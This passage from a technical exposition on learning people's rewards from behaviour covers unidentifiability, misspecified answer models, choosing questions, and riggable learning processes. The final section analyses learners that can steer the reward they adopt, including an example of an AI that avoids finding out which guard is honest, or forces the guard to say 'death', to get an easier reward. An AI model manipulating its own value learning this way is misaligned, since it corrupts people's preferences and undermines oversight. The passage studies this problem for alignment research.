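| 2 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| No limit | 0.994 | 0.013 | 0.98 |

The same answers make the learners diverge. B switches to the stethoscope after one answer, while A grows more certain of the money. If the relatives keep saying "banker" instead, the learners swap opinions, with A falling to 0.32 and B rising to 0.83.

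They can also fail to agree when they trust the relatives equally. If both think the relatives are honest with probability 0.95, their odds fall by at most a factor of 19 (0.95/0.05), however many "doctor" answers they hear. A's probability stops falling at 0.32, so A keeps taking the money, while B takes the stethoscope. A could switch only if it put the probability that the relatives are teasing below 1/91, or about 1 per cent.

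### Planner and reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this kind of ambiguity is general. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, mistakes and biases. Even an observer who knows the person's policy π completely learns only that p(R) = π, and for every reward function some planner makes this true. At least three explanations fit a cousin who always takes the money:

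| Planner | Reward function | What a learner with this reward function does |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the best action | Banker reward | Takes the money |
| Anti-rational: picks the worst action | Negative of the banker reward | Avoids the money |
| Indifferent: takes the money whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Anything |

Watching the cousin in other environments doesn't help, because an anti-rational person with the negative reward behaves like a rational person with the original reward in every environment. Asking the cousin doesn't help either, because what people say is part of their behaviour, so the same three explanations fit it.

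Suppose a learner gives the first explanation probability w and the second 1 − w. No observation of the cousin will change w. The learner's mean reward for the money is 10w − 10(1 − w) = 10(2w − 1), so it takes the money if w is above 1/2 and avoids it if w is below 1/2.

Hedging can only partly limit regret. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that every policy has, under some reward function, at least half the largest regret possible for any policy. For example, if a child must pick one of two objects, each worth between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2. Tossing a coin limits it to 1, and no other way of choosing does better.

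### The appeal to simplicity

Armstrong and Mindermann argue in two steps that favoring simple explanations does not solve the problem. One could do this by measuring each planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes it, and halving the pair's prior probability for every extra bit.

The first step shows that absurd pairs are among the simplest. Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that fits produces the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Given the policy, it takes only a few more instructions to write "do this whatever the reward" or "the reward is 1 for doing this and 0 otherwise". Putting a minus sign on both the planner and the reward also takes only a few more instructions, so the true pair and its opposite are about equally complex.

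The second step is a conjecture that the pair people would find reasonable is much more complex, because it has to include the size of every bias. In one cited experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair would have to include the reason this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The second step is weaker. The reasonable pair may be complex and still be the simplest way to produce the person's behaviour. The absurd pairs would then have to contain it, which would make them slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann's best evidence against this is that judgements of what counts as irrational vary between cultures, and even within one person. If behaviour alone determined what counts as irrational, we would expect these judgements to vary less.

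If the minus signs add ten bits to the opposite pair's program, the simplicity prior favours the original pair by about 1,000 to 1. But program length depends on the programming language, and the opposite pair is shorter in some languages, so choosing a language is another way of choosing a prior.

One might also object that the argument would rule out simplicity in physics, where one could put all of history into the initial conditions and leave the laws empty. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains why preferences differ from physics. Data never change the relative probability of two physical theories that make the same predictions, but this doesn't matter in practice because either theory will do. Two accounts of a person can also make the same predictions, yet recommend opposite ways of helping them.

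Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that observation can't supply. They note that people routinely judge each other's mistakes and often agree, so people must share some such assumptions. These can be modest. For example, if A and B both assume that the relatives do better than chance, they rule out teasing and converge as before. More generally, the agreement condition for rewards also applies to planner-reward pairs, so the learners don't need the same probabilities for every planner.

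*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers the reward of a person who is still learning the task, without assuming that the person is noisily optimal or learns greedily.

### Slight doubt about the answers

If certainty about the answer model leads to agreement, near-certainty might seem to lead to near-agreement. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, proved that it doesn't always. In their model, two people with different priors see the same endless series of signals. Neither knows exactly how often each signal occurs in each state of the world, so each has a probability density f over the possible frequencies. If every frequency has a positive density, unlimited signals reveal the true frequency ρ but not the state. In the child's case,

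final odds = prior odds × f(ρ | banker) / f(ρ | doctor).

The following numbers are adapted from their main example. A is 99.9 per cent sure that people are right between 79.5 and 80.5 per cent of the time, and B is equally sure that they are right between 81.5 and 82.5 per cent of the time. Each spreads the remaining 0.1 per cent of probability evenly over all frequencies.

| Long-run share of "doctor" answers | A's final probability of the banker reward | B's final probability | A takes | B takes |
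|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | below 0.0001 | 0.20 | stethoscope | money |
| 82 per cent | 0.90 | below 0.0001 | money | stethoscope |
| 75 per cent | 0.90 | 0.20 | money | money |

A learner that sees a share outside its expected range concludes that it has misunderstood the answers and returns to its prior. Acemoglu and colleagues compare this to a search for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites is strong evidence of a programme, but residue everywhere in the country suggests faulty instruments.

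Before the answers arrive, A is 99.9 per cent sure that it will learn the truth and equally sure that B won't. B believes the reverse. Acemoglu and colleagues' theorem states that any answer model has a version with arbitrarily little doubt about how the person answers in which each learner is almost certain that it will learn the truth and that a substantial disagreement will remain. This is compatible with the merging theorem, because the two learners still come to agree about future answers.

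The disagreement can take a long time to appear. If the share is 80 per cent, B needs roughly 12,000 answers to give up its range of 81.5 to 82.5 per cent. Until then, B treats the answers as evidence for the doctor reward, so both learners take the stethoscope after the first few dozen answers. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this near-agreement can last arbitrarily long if the initial doubt is small enough.

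They also give conditions that restore agreement. One is that both people consider the same frequencies possible in each state, and that no frequency is possible in two states. Another applies when each person's density peaks around a best guess and the peaks become narrower. The disagreement then disappears if the tails fall off quickly, as in a normal distribution, but some of it remains if they fall off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution. (One list in the paper reverses these two cases.) With thin tails, a share of 80 per cent still convinces a learner that expected 82 under the doctor reward, because it is 2 points from that prediction and 62 points from the banker reward's. In the table above, B's density was flat outside its range, so both distances counted the same.

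The remaining disagreement may also be too small to matter. For two people with even priors and a Pareto density with exponent 2, Acemoglu and colleagues' formula gives a final gap of 0.1 if their best guesses are 70 and 90 per cent. If their best guesses are 80 and 82 per cent, the gap is only 0.001, which would rarely change a policy.

### A mistake that all the learners share

Learners who never doubt their answer model avoid this problem, but they may agree on the wrong reward. Suppose the relatives admire doctors, so they say "doctor" 90 per cent of the time if medicine is right for the child and 70 per cent of the time even if banking is right. A and B both assume that people are right 80 per cent of the time. If the banker reward is right, the surplus of "doctor" answers grows by an average of 0.4 per answer. B switches to the stethoscope after 2.5 answers on average and A after 10,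 and both become almost certain of the doctor reward. They give up a reward of 10 even though the true reward was on their list from the start, unlike in the earlier teacher example.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior of a learner with a wrong model concentrates on a limited set of candidates. The set may contain more than one candidate, and the posterior need not converge within it. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that the posterior still concentrates on the candidates closest to the truth in relative entropy when there are infinitely many candidates. Here the doctor reward misses the true answer frequencies by 0.04 bits per answer and the banker reward by 0.84, so the posterior concentrates on the doctor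 reward. Agreement between A and B is no evidence that they are right, because more learners with the same answer model would also agree with them.

A share of 70 per cent fits neither reward, which is a sign that the answer model may be wrong. But A and B are certain of their model, so they attribute the mismatch to chance however long it lasts. If they had the slight doubt from the previous example, both would have gone back to their priors and taken the money, which is correct here. Doubt about the answer model can therefore prevent a shared mistake, although it can also prevent agreement.

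A learner's actions sometimes fail to converge when they affect the evidence it sees (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019, *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*). For example, a learner that chooses whom to ask may never settle on one way of behaving.

### Which errors are harmless

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which errors inverse reinforcement learning can tolerate in its answer model. Let f be the answer model that the learner assumes and g the true one, where each turns a reward function into a policy. If the true reward is R₁, the learner sees g(R₁) and adopts some reward R₂ for which f(R₂) = g(R₁). The 2024 paper calls f robust to the error if at least one such R₂ always exists, every such R₂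 is within a chosen distance of R₁, and the same distance limit holds when f is the true model. The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. For almost all pairs of rewards it is close to 0.5.

Some large errors are harmless if the learner only needs an optimal policy. Suppose it assumes Boltzmann mistakes, but the cousin's mistakes follow another pattern in which the best action is still the most frequent one in every state. The learner takes frequent actions to be valuable, so it still identifies the best action in every state. A wrong guess about how reliable the cousin is matters even less. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it only rescales the learned reward when experts maximise reward plus an entropy bonus. Two learners who disagree only about the cousin's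 reliability will therefore have the same optimal policy.

A learner that is wrong about how far ahead the cousin looks can end up with the opposite policy. Suppose the money is worth 3 and the stethoscope 1, but the money is two turns further away. With a discount rate of 0.5, the cousin values the money at 0.75 and usually takes the stethoscope. A learner that assumes a rate of 0.9, and knows that the stethoscope is worth 1, concludes that the money is worth 0.75/0.81, or about 0.93. When both objects are equally close, it therefore picks the stethoscope, although the money is worth more to the cousin.

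Chan, Critch and Dragan compared such errors with the effect of irrationality in *Human irrationality* (2021). They simulated people with various biases and inferred their rewards twice, once with the correct model of the bias and once assuming Boltzmann mistakes. The wrong model did far more harm than any difference between the biases. A learner can also be wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who can't judge a cheaper product on its merits. A robot that doesn't account for this will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot takes the person's choice for the worst one available and learns the opposite of the true reward.

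People may also judge behaviour by where it leads, while the learner assumes that they judge only the reward along the way. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a loop of three states. The first gives no reward and leads to the second with probability ε per attempt. The second gives a reward of −1 per turn and leads to the third, which gives a reward of M and returns to the start. With ε = 0.1 and M = 10, the best policy averages a reward of 0.75 per turn. People rate the second state highly because the reward of M comes next. A learner that mistakes this rating for reward stays in the second state forever and receives −1 per turn.

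Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous answer model, including the Boltzmann model, is robust to all small changes in the observed policy. For example, if the cousin takes the money 50.5 per cent of the time and the learner assumes β = 1, the money seems to be worth 0.02 more than the stethoscope. If the observed share drops by one percentage point, the stethoscope seems better. This mistake hardly matters if β really is 1, because the money is worth only 0.02 more. But if the cousin is so erratic that β is 0.002, the money is worth 10 more. Excluding small rewards doesn't solve the problem, because potential shaping can make a reward function large without changing which policies are better.

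Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also found that an arbitrarily small error in the answer model can cause a large error in the reward, but their construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. They then assumed that the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in the reward's parameters. Roughly, this means that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action more attractive. Under this assumption, the expected squared error in the parameters is at most a constant times the relative entropy between the person's policy and the assumed one. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) similarly derives an explicit error term for a learner with an imperfect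 model of the environment.

Such bounds can be very loose. If a person's discount rate is 0.8 but the learner assumes 0.9, and there are five actions and rewards between −1 and 1, Hong and colleagues' formula gives an upper bound of 50 nats on the relative entropy (a nat is about 1.44 bits), although the relative entropy in this problem can never exceed about 22 nats.

Their experiments are more encouraging. Ten people played Lunar Lander, trying to steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad whose position the learner had to infer. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a model to imitate them, then gave the learner a series of answer models ranging from a near-optimal player to this imitation. The closer the answer model was to the imitation, the smaller the error in the inferred position, and no small modelling error produced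 a large error in the reward. However, the learner had to infer only one number, which left far less room for mistakes than inferring a separate reward for every state would.

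## Choosing the questions

When the evidence leaves too many possibilities open, better questions can help. A designer can set the same questions for every learner, or each learner can choose its own. One fixed set of questions can be better than another regardless of the learners' priors. If the learners choose, their priors also determine what evidence they see, and two learners who would agree after seeing the same answers may never ask the questions that would produce those answers.

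### Questions that are better for every prior

Suppose the parent names the right career 80 per cent of the time and an aunt does so 60 per cent of the time. A child who can ask only one of them should ask the parent, whatever its prior and whatever the careers pay. If the child has a plan for each answer the aunt might give, it can ask the parent instead, flip the answer with probability 1/3 and follow the same plan. The flipped answer is right with probability 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6, the same as the aunt's, so the child does as well as it would have with the aunt. If it doesn't flip the answer, it may do better.

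Blackwell's theorem, which supported the strictest definition of equivalent queries, also covers such comparisons. According to *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026), every Bayesian decision maker does at least as well with the first question as with the second, in every decision problem, exactly when the second is a noisy version of the first. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* adds that a designer can check this by comparing the posteriors under a single prior that rules nothing out. The designer doesn't need to know the learners' own priors. Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* shows that the ranking also holds when the same extra question is added to both sides, provided its answer is independent of the others. For example, if asking the parent is at least as good as asking the aunt, then asking the parent and a teacher is at least as good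 as asking the aunt and the same teacher.

Many pairs of questions have no such ranking. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, showed that with two candidates the comparison comes down to two error rates, which here are how often the child mistakes a banker for a doctor and how often it does the reverse. This makes it possible to work out how many aunts are as good as one parent, if the aunts' mistakes are independent:

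| Number of aunts | Compared with one parent |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | The parent is at least as good for every prior |
| 4 to 16 | It depends on the prior and the payoffs |
| 17 or more | The aunts are at least as good for every prior |

When three aunts agree, they change the odds by a factor of 1.5³, or 3.4, which is less than the parent's 4. When four agree, the factor is 5.1, so they can persuade a child whom the parent can't. But four aunts seldom all agree. Learner B's expected reward rises by 0.24 if it asks the parent and by 0.05 if it asks four aunts. A learner that gives the banker reward a probability of 0.31 gains nothing from asking the parent and 0.01 from asking the four aunts. A majority of 17 aunts is right 80.1 per cent of the time, which is enough to replace the parent entirely.

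Two weaker orders rank more pairs. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) studies questions that one can repeat many times before deciding, in a world whose state changes. With two candidates, its order ranks one question above another if the first question's most extreme posteriors lie outside the second's, so asking four aunts ranks above asking the parent. Rosenthal's *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) uses no priors. The decision maker sees the full distribution of answers from a population and prepares for the worst population that fits it. Suppose a large school wants to know the share m of its pupils for whom banking is right. If it asks every pupil's parent, a share of 0.2 + 0.6m will say "banker", and if it asks every pupil's aunt, the share is 0.4 + 0.2m. Either survey reveals m exactly, so the two tie. Rosenthal proves that one question is at least as good as another in this sense exactly when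 it leaves no more populations that fit the answers.

A better question makes each learner better off by its own estimate, but it doesn't always bring their choices closer together. After one answer from the aunt, A and B both still take the money, whatever she says, but the parent's answer can lead them to choose differently.

### Tasks that rule out more rewards

With unlimited data, the reliability of a single answer matters less than which rewards the data can distinguish. Each new task rules out the rewards that don't fit the expert's behaviour in it. By the agreement condition, no more tasks are needed once all the remaining rewards have the same optimal policies.

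Suppose the older cousin always acts optimally, can collect only one object, and values the money at 3 and the stethoscope at 1. In a single grid, the cousin's choice shows only which object is better there. A designer can learn more by moving the money further away. With a discount rate of 0.9, the cousin takes the money when it is 10 turns further away than the stethoscope, but not when it is 11. The money must therefore be worth between 2.87 and 3.19 times as much as the stethoscope, and any learner that sees both grids will rule out every other ratio.

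*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) turned this idea into an algorithm for rewards that depend only on the state. It distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity. *Representational* ambiguity is in the reward's units and zero point, and does not affect behaviour in any environment. *Experimental* ambiguity arises because the expert has faced too few environments, and a learner that can design environments freely can remove it.

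Their algorithm first finds the best and worst states by a knockout tournament, in which the expert can stay in one state of a pair or move to the other. One environment can hold many of these pairs. The algorithm then offers the expert a standard gamble in each remaining state, where the expert can stay or take a lottery between the best and worst states. By adjusting the odds of each lottery up or down after every choice, it narrows down all the values at once. With d states and an error of at most ε on a scale from 0 to 1, the number of environments it needs grows only as log(d/ε). For 100 states and an error of 0.01, 20 environments are enough, with seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and six for the lotteries.

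One ambiguity remains no matter how many environments the learner observes the expert in. An expert whose reward is the same everywhere is indifferent between all policies, so it might happen to behave exactly like an expert who wants money. The learner can't rule this out, but it rarely matters, because a constant reward gives the learner no reason to prefer any policy.

Few designers can arrange any environment they like. When the choice is limited, Amin and Singh pick the environment that is guaranteed to rule out the most rewards, whatever the expert does. They measure the set of remaining rewards by its volume or its prior probability. Learners with different priors may therefore pick different environments, although a given result rules out the same rewards for both. If the measure is prior probability, this method comes within 0.01 of the probability that the best possible strategy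 is guaranteed to rule out, using at most 4.6 times as many environments.

They tested it on mazes of 10 by 10 squares, where the learner could add or remove walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With only one maze, the estimated reward of at least one square was off by more than 5, even with the best combination of maze and selection rule they tried. They report that choosing a series of mazes this way was effective at identifying the reward.

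A learner can also choose among situations within a single environment. In *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Melo and Lopes let the learner ask the expert for the demonstrations it would find most informative, and they prove a bound on how many it needs.

### When someone else sets the tasks

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the reward into two parts. The first covers what the person cares about in every task, such as health or the law, and the second is specific to the task at hand, such as parking the car. The learner knows only the second part, but the person acts on the sum of both.

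The designer can use the known part of the reward to measure the unknown part. Suppose the cousin can stay in a square or leave for a neutral one, and the designer adds a known bonus or penalty for staying. If the cousin stays at a penalty of 0.25 but leaves at 0.5, the square's reward is between 0.25 and 0.5. One demonstration can test every square at once, so the number of demonstrations needed depends on the accuracy required, not the number of squares. For rewards between −1 and 1 and an error of at most 0.01, seven demonstrations are enough. The known rewards also fix the units, so only an added constant remains unknown.

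A harder case is one where the learner has no say over the tasks, and an adversary may even choose them. The learner proposes a policy for each task. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, the person demonstrates the best one, and the learner counts a mistake. The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in d dimensions that contains every reward it still considers possible, and plans with the reward at its centre. A mistake shows that the true reward lies in a particular half. The learner discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left, which reduces the volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d+1))). The region can't shrink for ever, because a small neighbourhood of the true reward always survives, so the number of mistakes is at most

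2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε).

On a grid of 25 squares, d is 24, because one square serves as the zero point. With ε = 0.1, the bound is about 6,300 mistakes. Amin and colleagues also prove that any algorithm can be forced to make a number of mistakes that grows as d log(1/ε). Their construction gives roughly 40 here, far below the first bound.

This guarantee is about behaviour. If the same task comes up every day, the learner copies the first demonstration, makes no more mistakes and learns nothing else about the reward. After a finite number of mistakes, two learners that both use such an algorithm will come within ε of the best policy on every task that arrives. They may still have very different estimates of the reward, so one could make a mistake on an unfamiliar task that the other does not.

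The person has to notice the mistakes, and how they respond matters. In the version where the person demonstrates a single trajectory, they start from the state where the learner went wrong. If they started from the beginning, a good policy might never reach that state, and the demonstration would give the learner no information about the mistake.

### Experts with different problems

If the experts are noisy, two environments can be enough. Cao and colleagues consider two experts with the same reward function and entropy bonus but different transition probabilities or discount rates. Observing one expert leaves a number v(s) undetermined for every state. With two experts, v¹ and v² must give the same reward, which rules out most choices.

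Cao and colleagues call the two environments *value-distinguishing* if

v¹(s) − γ₁ E₁[v¹(s′)] = v²(s) − γ₂ E₂[v²(s′)] for every state s and action a

is possible only when v¹ or v² is constant. The data then determine the reward up to an added constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this definition into the rank test that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour later refined with their angle. Their version also allows the two experts to have different discount rates. For the child's grid of 25 squares and 5 actions, the test involves 125 equations in 50 unknowns and requires a rank of 49. The missing one is the added constant.

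The two experts can even share an environment if one is more patient than the other. In the earlier example of potential shaping, entering a corridor added 1.8 to the reward and leaving it on the next turn subtracted 2. At a discount rate of 0.9, the bonus and the penalty cancel out. An expert with a discount rate of 0.5 counts the later penalty as 1, so the detour is worth 0.8. If this expert shows no preference for the corridor, the shaped reward must be wrong.

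When only the discount rates differ, Rolland and colleagues' condition is that the differences between the actions' transition tables, stacked together, have rank |S| − 1. This means that if a quantity's expected next value never depends on the action, the quantity must be the same in every state. The child's grid meets this condition because the child can always stay where it is or step to the next square, so such a quantity must be the same in neighbouring squares, and therefore everywhere.

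A deadline can replace a second expert, because an expert faces a different problem with ten turns left than with two. Cao and colleagues prove that one expert is then enough under certain conditions. The reward must stay the same from turn to turn, and the learner must know the value of whatever follows the deadline and see how the expert's choices change as it approaches. If each move has only one possible result, the expert can stay in the starting state, and every state is within k moves of it, a deadline of k + 1 turns is long enough. For an expert who starts in a corner of the child's grid, a deadline of nine turns is long enough.

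Some features of a reward cannot be learned from observing any number of experts. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an *exogenous variable*, such as the weather, whose changes depend only on its own previous value. Adding a bonus for every rainy day changes no expert's behaviour, because no expert can affect whether it rains. Amin and colleagues found the same obstacle in their setting, where a learner cannot detect a change to the reward that adds the same total to every policy.

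This ambiguity is usually harmless. If the learner can't affect the weather either, it will choose the same policy whether or not it thinks people like rain. But if it later gets to decide where people live, its prior opinion about rain will start to matter. Rolland and colleagues therefore also give a condition under which two experts' behaviour is enough to find an optimal policy in a particular third environment, even though the reward remains uncertain. They show that a short list of known features makes identification easier, because the learner then has to find only one weight for each feature.

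### What a question is worth

A learner that chooses its own questions has to decide whether to ask at all. The *value of a question* is the expected reward of the best policy after the answer, minus the expected reward of the best policy without it:

value = E[ max over π of E(reward of π | answer) ] − max over π of E(reward of π).

The value is never negative if asking only reveals the right reward and doesn't change it, because the learner can always ignore the answer.

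Suppose each question subtracts 0.1 from the reward, and everyone the child can ask is right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. As before, one answer raises B's expected reward from 2 to 2.24. This gain of 0.24 is more than the 0.1 subtracted, so B asks.

A takes the money after either answer, so a single answer is worth nothing to it. Several answers could change its choice, but even perfect information would be worth only 0.1, since A sees a one-in-ten chance of gaining 1. A single question costs at least that much, and the answers are far from perfect, so A never asks.

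B's best plan is to keep asking until either answer leads by two. This takes 2.9 questions on average and gives B the right career with probability 0.94, whichever reward is correct. Including the cost of the questions, B expects 2.34. If the doctor reward is correct, B will most likely end up with the stethoscope while A keeps the money. Neither has a reason to ask anything more, so the disagreement is permanent.

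These two learners would almost certainly have agreed if they had both been given the same twenty answers. Both give every candidate a positive probability, and both have the correct answer model. But the merging theorem also assumes that both learners see the same evidence, and here they don't, because A doesn't think the answers are worth asking for.

By its own estimate, A is right not to ask. With a single choice to make, it would ask only if the penalty for a question were below about 0.033. If the child had to make the same choice on four separate days, A would ask before the first one, because the payoffs would be four times as high and the penalty would stay the same. A designer who wants the learners to agree can therefore lower the penalty or require a minimum number of questions.

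### When learning stops early

Economists discovered this problem while studying how sellers set prices. A seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price can learn about it by trying different prices, but an informative price may earn little. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who chooses from a finite set of prices and always acts optimally given its beliefs. Such a seller may never learn the true demand. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, proved that, under general conditions, a decision maker's beliefs converge, but not necessarily to the truth. The best strategy leads to complete learning in some problems but not in others.

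Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, give a simple case. A seller knows that the chance of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. Both formulas give 0.5 at a price of 1, so the seller cannot learn from sales at that price which one is correct. A seller that always charges the price it expects to earn most on the next sale will choose exactly 1 if it gives the second formula a probability of 2/3. It will then charge 1 forever and never change its beliefs. It loses about 8 per cent of its possible revenue if the first formula is correct and about 6 per cent if the second is. Harrison and colleagues show that a seller with other starting beliefs can also drift towards an uninformative price.

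The remedy is to avoid such prices. Harrison and colleagues prove that a seller's beliefs approach the truth exponentially fast if its prices always keep the two predictions at least some fixed distance apart. They also describe two modified versions of the short-sighted policy. With either one, the seller's total expected loss, compared with a seller who knows the demand, stays below a fixed limit however many customers come.

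A prior can also stop a learner from exploring by making the unknown look dangerous. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an extreme example using AIXI, a theoretical agent whose prior covers every computable environment and favours simple ones. What counts as simple depends on the choice of programming language. For any computable policy, Leike and Hutter constructed a "dogmatic" prior that gives high probability to environments where departing from that policy leads to zero reward forever. The agent then follows the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than some small amount, so it never learns that departing would not have this result.

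The dogma doesn't have to be strong. If B thought asking had a 15 per cent chance of leaving it with nothing, it would expect less than 2 from asking and would take the money at once. B could hold this belief indefinitely, since only asking could refute it.

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) later proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that an agent can recover from a bad prior by repeatedly drawing an environment at random from its posterior and following the best policy for that environment for a while. If the prior gives the true environment a positive probability, the agent's expected shortfall goes to zero. This result assumes that the agent sees its rewards. The child doesn't see its rewards, and once it has drawn a reward function it acts as if it were certain of it, so it would never give up reward for advice. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2021)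 also argue in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent that explores enough to guarantee eventual success will try whatever might destroy it.

### Rules for picking a question

Suppose the child has decided to have one free conversation, and has to choose between the parent and the two recruiters, who each name their own career whenever it is right for the child and otherwise flip a coin. The table gives three possible measures of each conversation:

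| Conversation | Information for A, bits | Information for B, bits | Value to A | Value to B | Largest expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Bank's recruiter | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Hospital's recruiter | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |

Under *expected information gain*, Lindley's measure, the two learners again question different recruiters. The measure depends on the prior and ignores the payoffs. B learns the most from the hospital's recruiter, but would take the money after either answer. A learner using this measure would also ask whether the money is worth 10 or 12, though the answer would not change A's or B's policy. The measure's advantage is that a learner like A, whose beliefs are far from the boundary of a cone, would keep gathering evidence even when no single answer could change its policy.

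Both learners go to the bank's recruiter if they choose questions by *expected improvement of the decision*, the value defined above. This value depends on the prior and the payoffs, and computing it can be slow when there are many possible questions. Viappiani and Boutilier's *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (2010) gives a shortcut for questions that ask a person to pick their favourite from a set. If people answer without mistakes, the best set to ask about is also the best set to offer, meaning the one from which the person's own pick would have the highest expected value. Finding a good set to offer is much easier, because adding one option at a time gives a result close to the best.

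This rule can fail if the learner looks only one question ahead. One conversation with a hospital recruiter is worth nothing to B, but two conversations with independent recruiters are worth 0.3, because two "doctor" answers would persuade B to take the stethoscope. With a penalty of 0.1 per conversation, a learner that looked one step ahead would not ask, but one that looked two steps ahead would.

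*Minimax regret* doesn't use the prior. Under this rule, the learner picks the question that will let it keep its largest expected regret (its shortfall from the best choice) as low as possible, choosing at random between careers if that helps. Without any conversation, the lowest figure is 0.91. Talking to the bank's recruiter reduces it to 0.48, a larger reduction than either of the others gives, so A and B both go there. Two learners with the same list of candidates will always make the same first choice under this rule, however different their priors are. Their choice depends instead on the payoffs, and so on the scale the designer chose for them. If the money paid 0.5 instead of 10, both learners would go to the parent.

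## When a learner can steer the reward it learns

Asking a question can have negative value for a learner that can steer what it learns. Such a learner may make an effort to hear an answer it already knows, or avoid a question because it knows the answer. Armstrong and colleagues study these learners in the paper that introduced the example of a child choosing between banking and medicine. In their version, the child permanently adopts the reward function named by the first parent it asks.

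This child tries to score well under the reward function it ends up with. The value of a policy π is therefore

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R(h),

where h runs over complete histories and R over candidate reward functions. The policy affects what the child achieves, R(h), but it can also affect which reward function the child adopts, through P(R | h). The child gains 9 by adopting the banker reward, which pays 10 instead of 1.

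### The three definitions

An environment μ gives the probability of each observation after each history and action. The learner has a prior over environments and updates it by Bayes' rule to get the posterior P(μ | h) after history h.

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if some rule η assigns probabilities to the reward functions in each environment, and

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h)

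for every reward function R and complete history h. The learner's actions can then help it find out which environment it is in, but they have no effect on which reward function goes with that environment. In the earlier sections, learners A and B were of this kind, because the right career was a fact that no question could change.

For the weaker condition, let e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h) R be the posterior mean reward after a complete history. A learning process is *unriggable* if, from every partial history h′, the expected mean

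Σ_h P(h | h′, π) e(h)

is the same for every policy π. Otherwise it is *riggable*. With an unriggable process, the learner can choose how much it finds out, but it can't expect to push the mean reward in a direction it likes. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because the posterior over environments averages back to the prior whatever the learner does, while the converse holds only if one may redescribe the environment.

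A careful learning procedure can be riggable even when a careless one isn't. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a less technical introduction to the paper, gives the example of an AI that has to find out whether people prefer cake or death. It can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. If it asks a guard at random and takes the answer as the truth, it may well get the wrong answer, but it can't steer the result. A more careful AI would first work out which guard is honest and accept an answer only from that guard. But if death is easier to provide than cake, and the honest guard will probably say "cake", this AI does better by never becoming sure who is honest. It could also force the honest guard to say "death".

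### One process under three priors

The rule "the first parent asked settles the reward" can be any of the three kinds, depending only on the child's prior over what its parents would say. In BD, one of the four possible environments, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor".

| Prior | Mother says "banker" | Father says "banker" | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing parents: BB or DD, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | Uninfluenceable |
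| Independent parents: BB, BD, DB and DD, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Split parents: certainly BD | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

When the parents agree, η assigns the banker reward to BB and the doctor reward to DD. The child can find out which of these environments it is in by asking either parent.

With independent parents, the child has an even chance of each reward function whichever parent it asks, so the process is unriggable. But it is not uninfluenceable. Let x be the probability that η gives the banker reward in BD. If the mother says "banker", the child is in BB or BD and is certain of the banker reward, so x must be 1. If the father says "doctor", the child is in BD or DD and is certain of the doctor reward, so x must be 0, and no rule η can satisfy both conditions.

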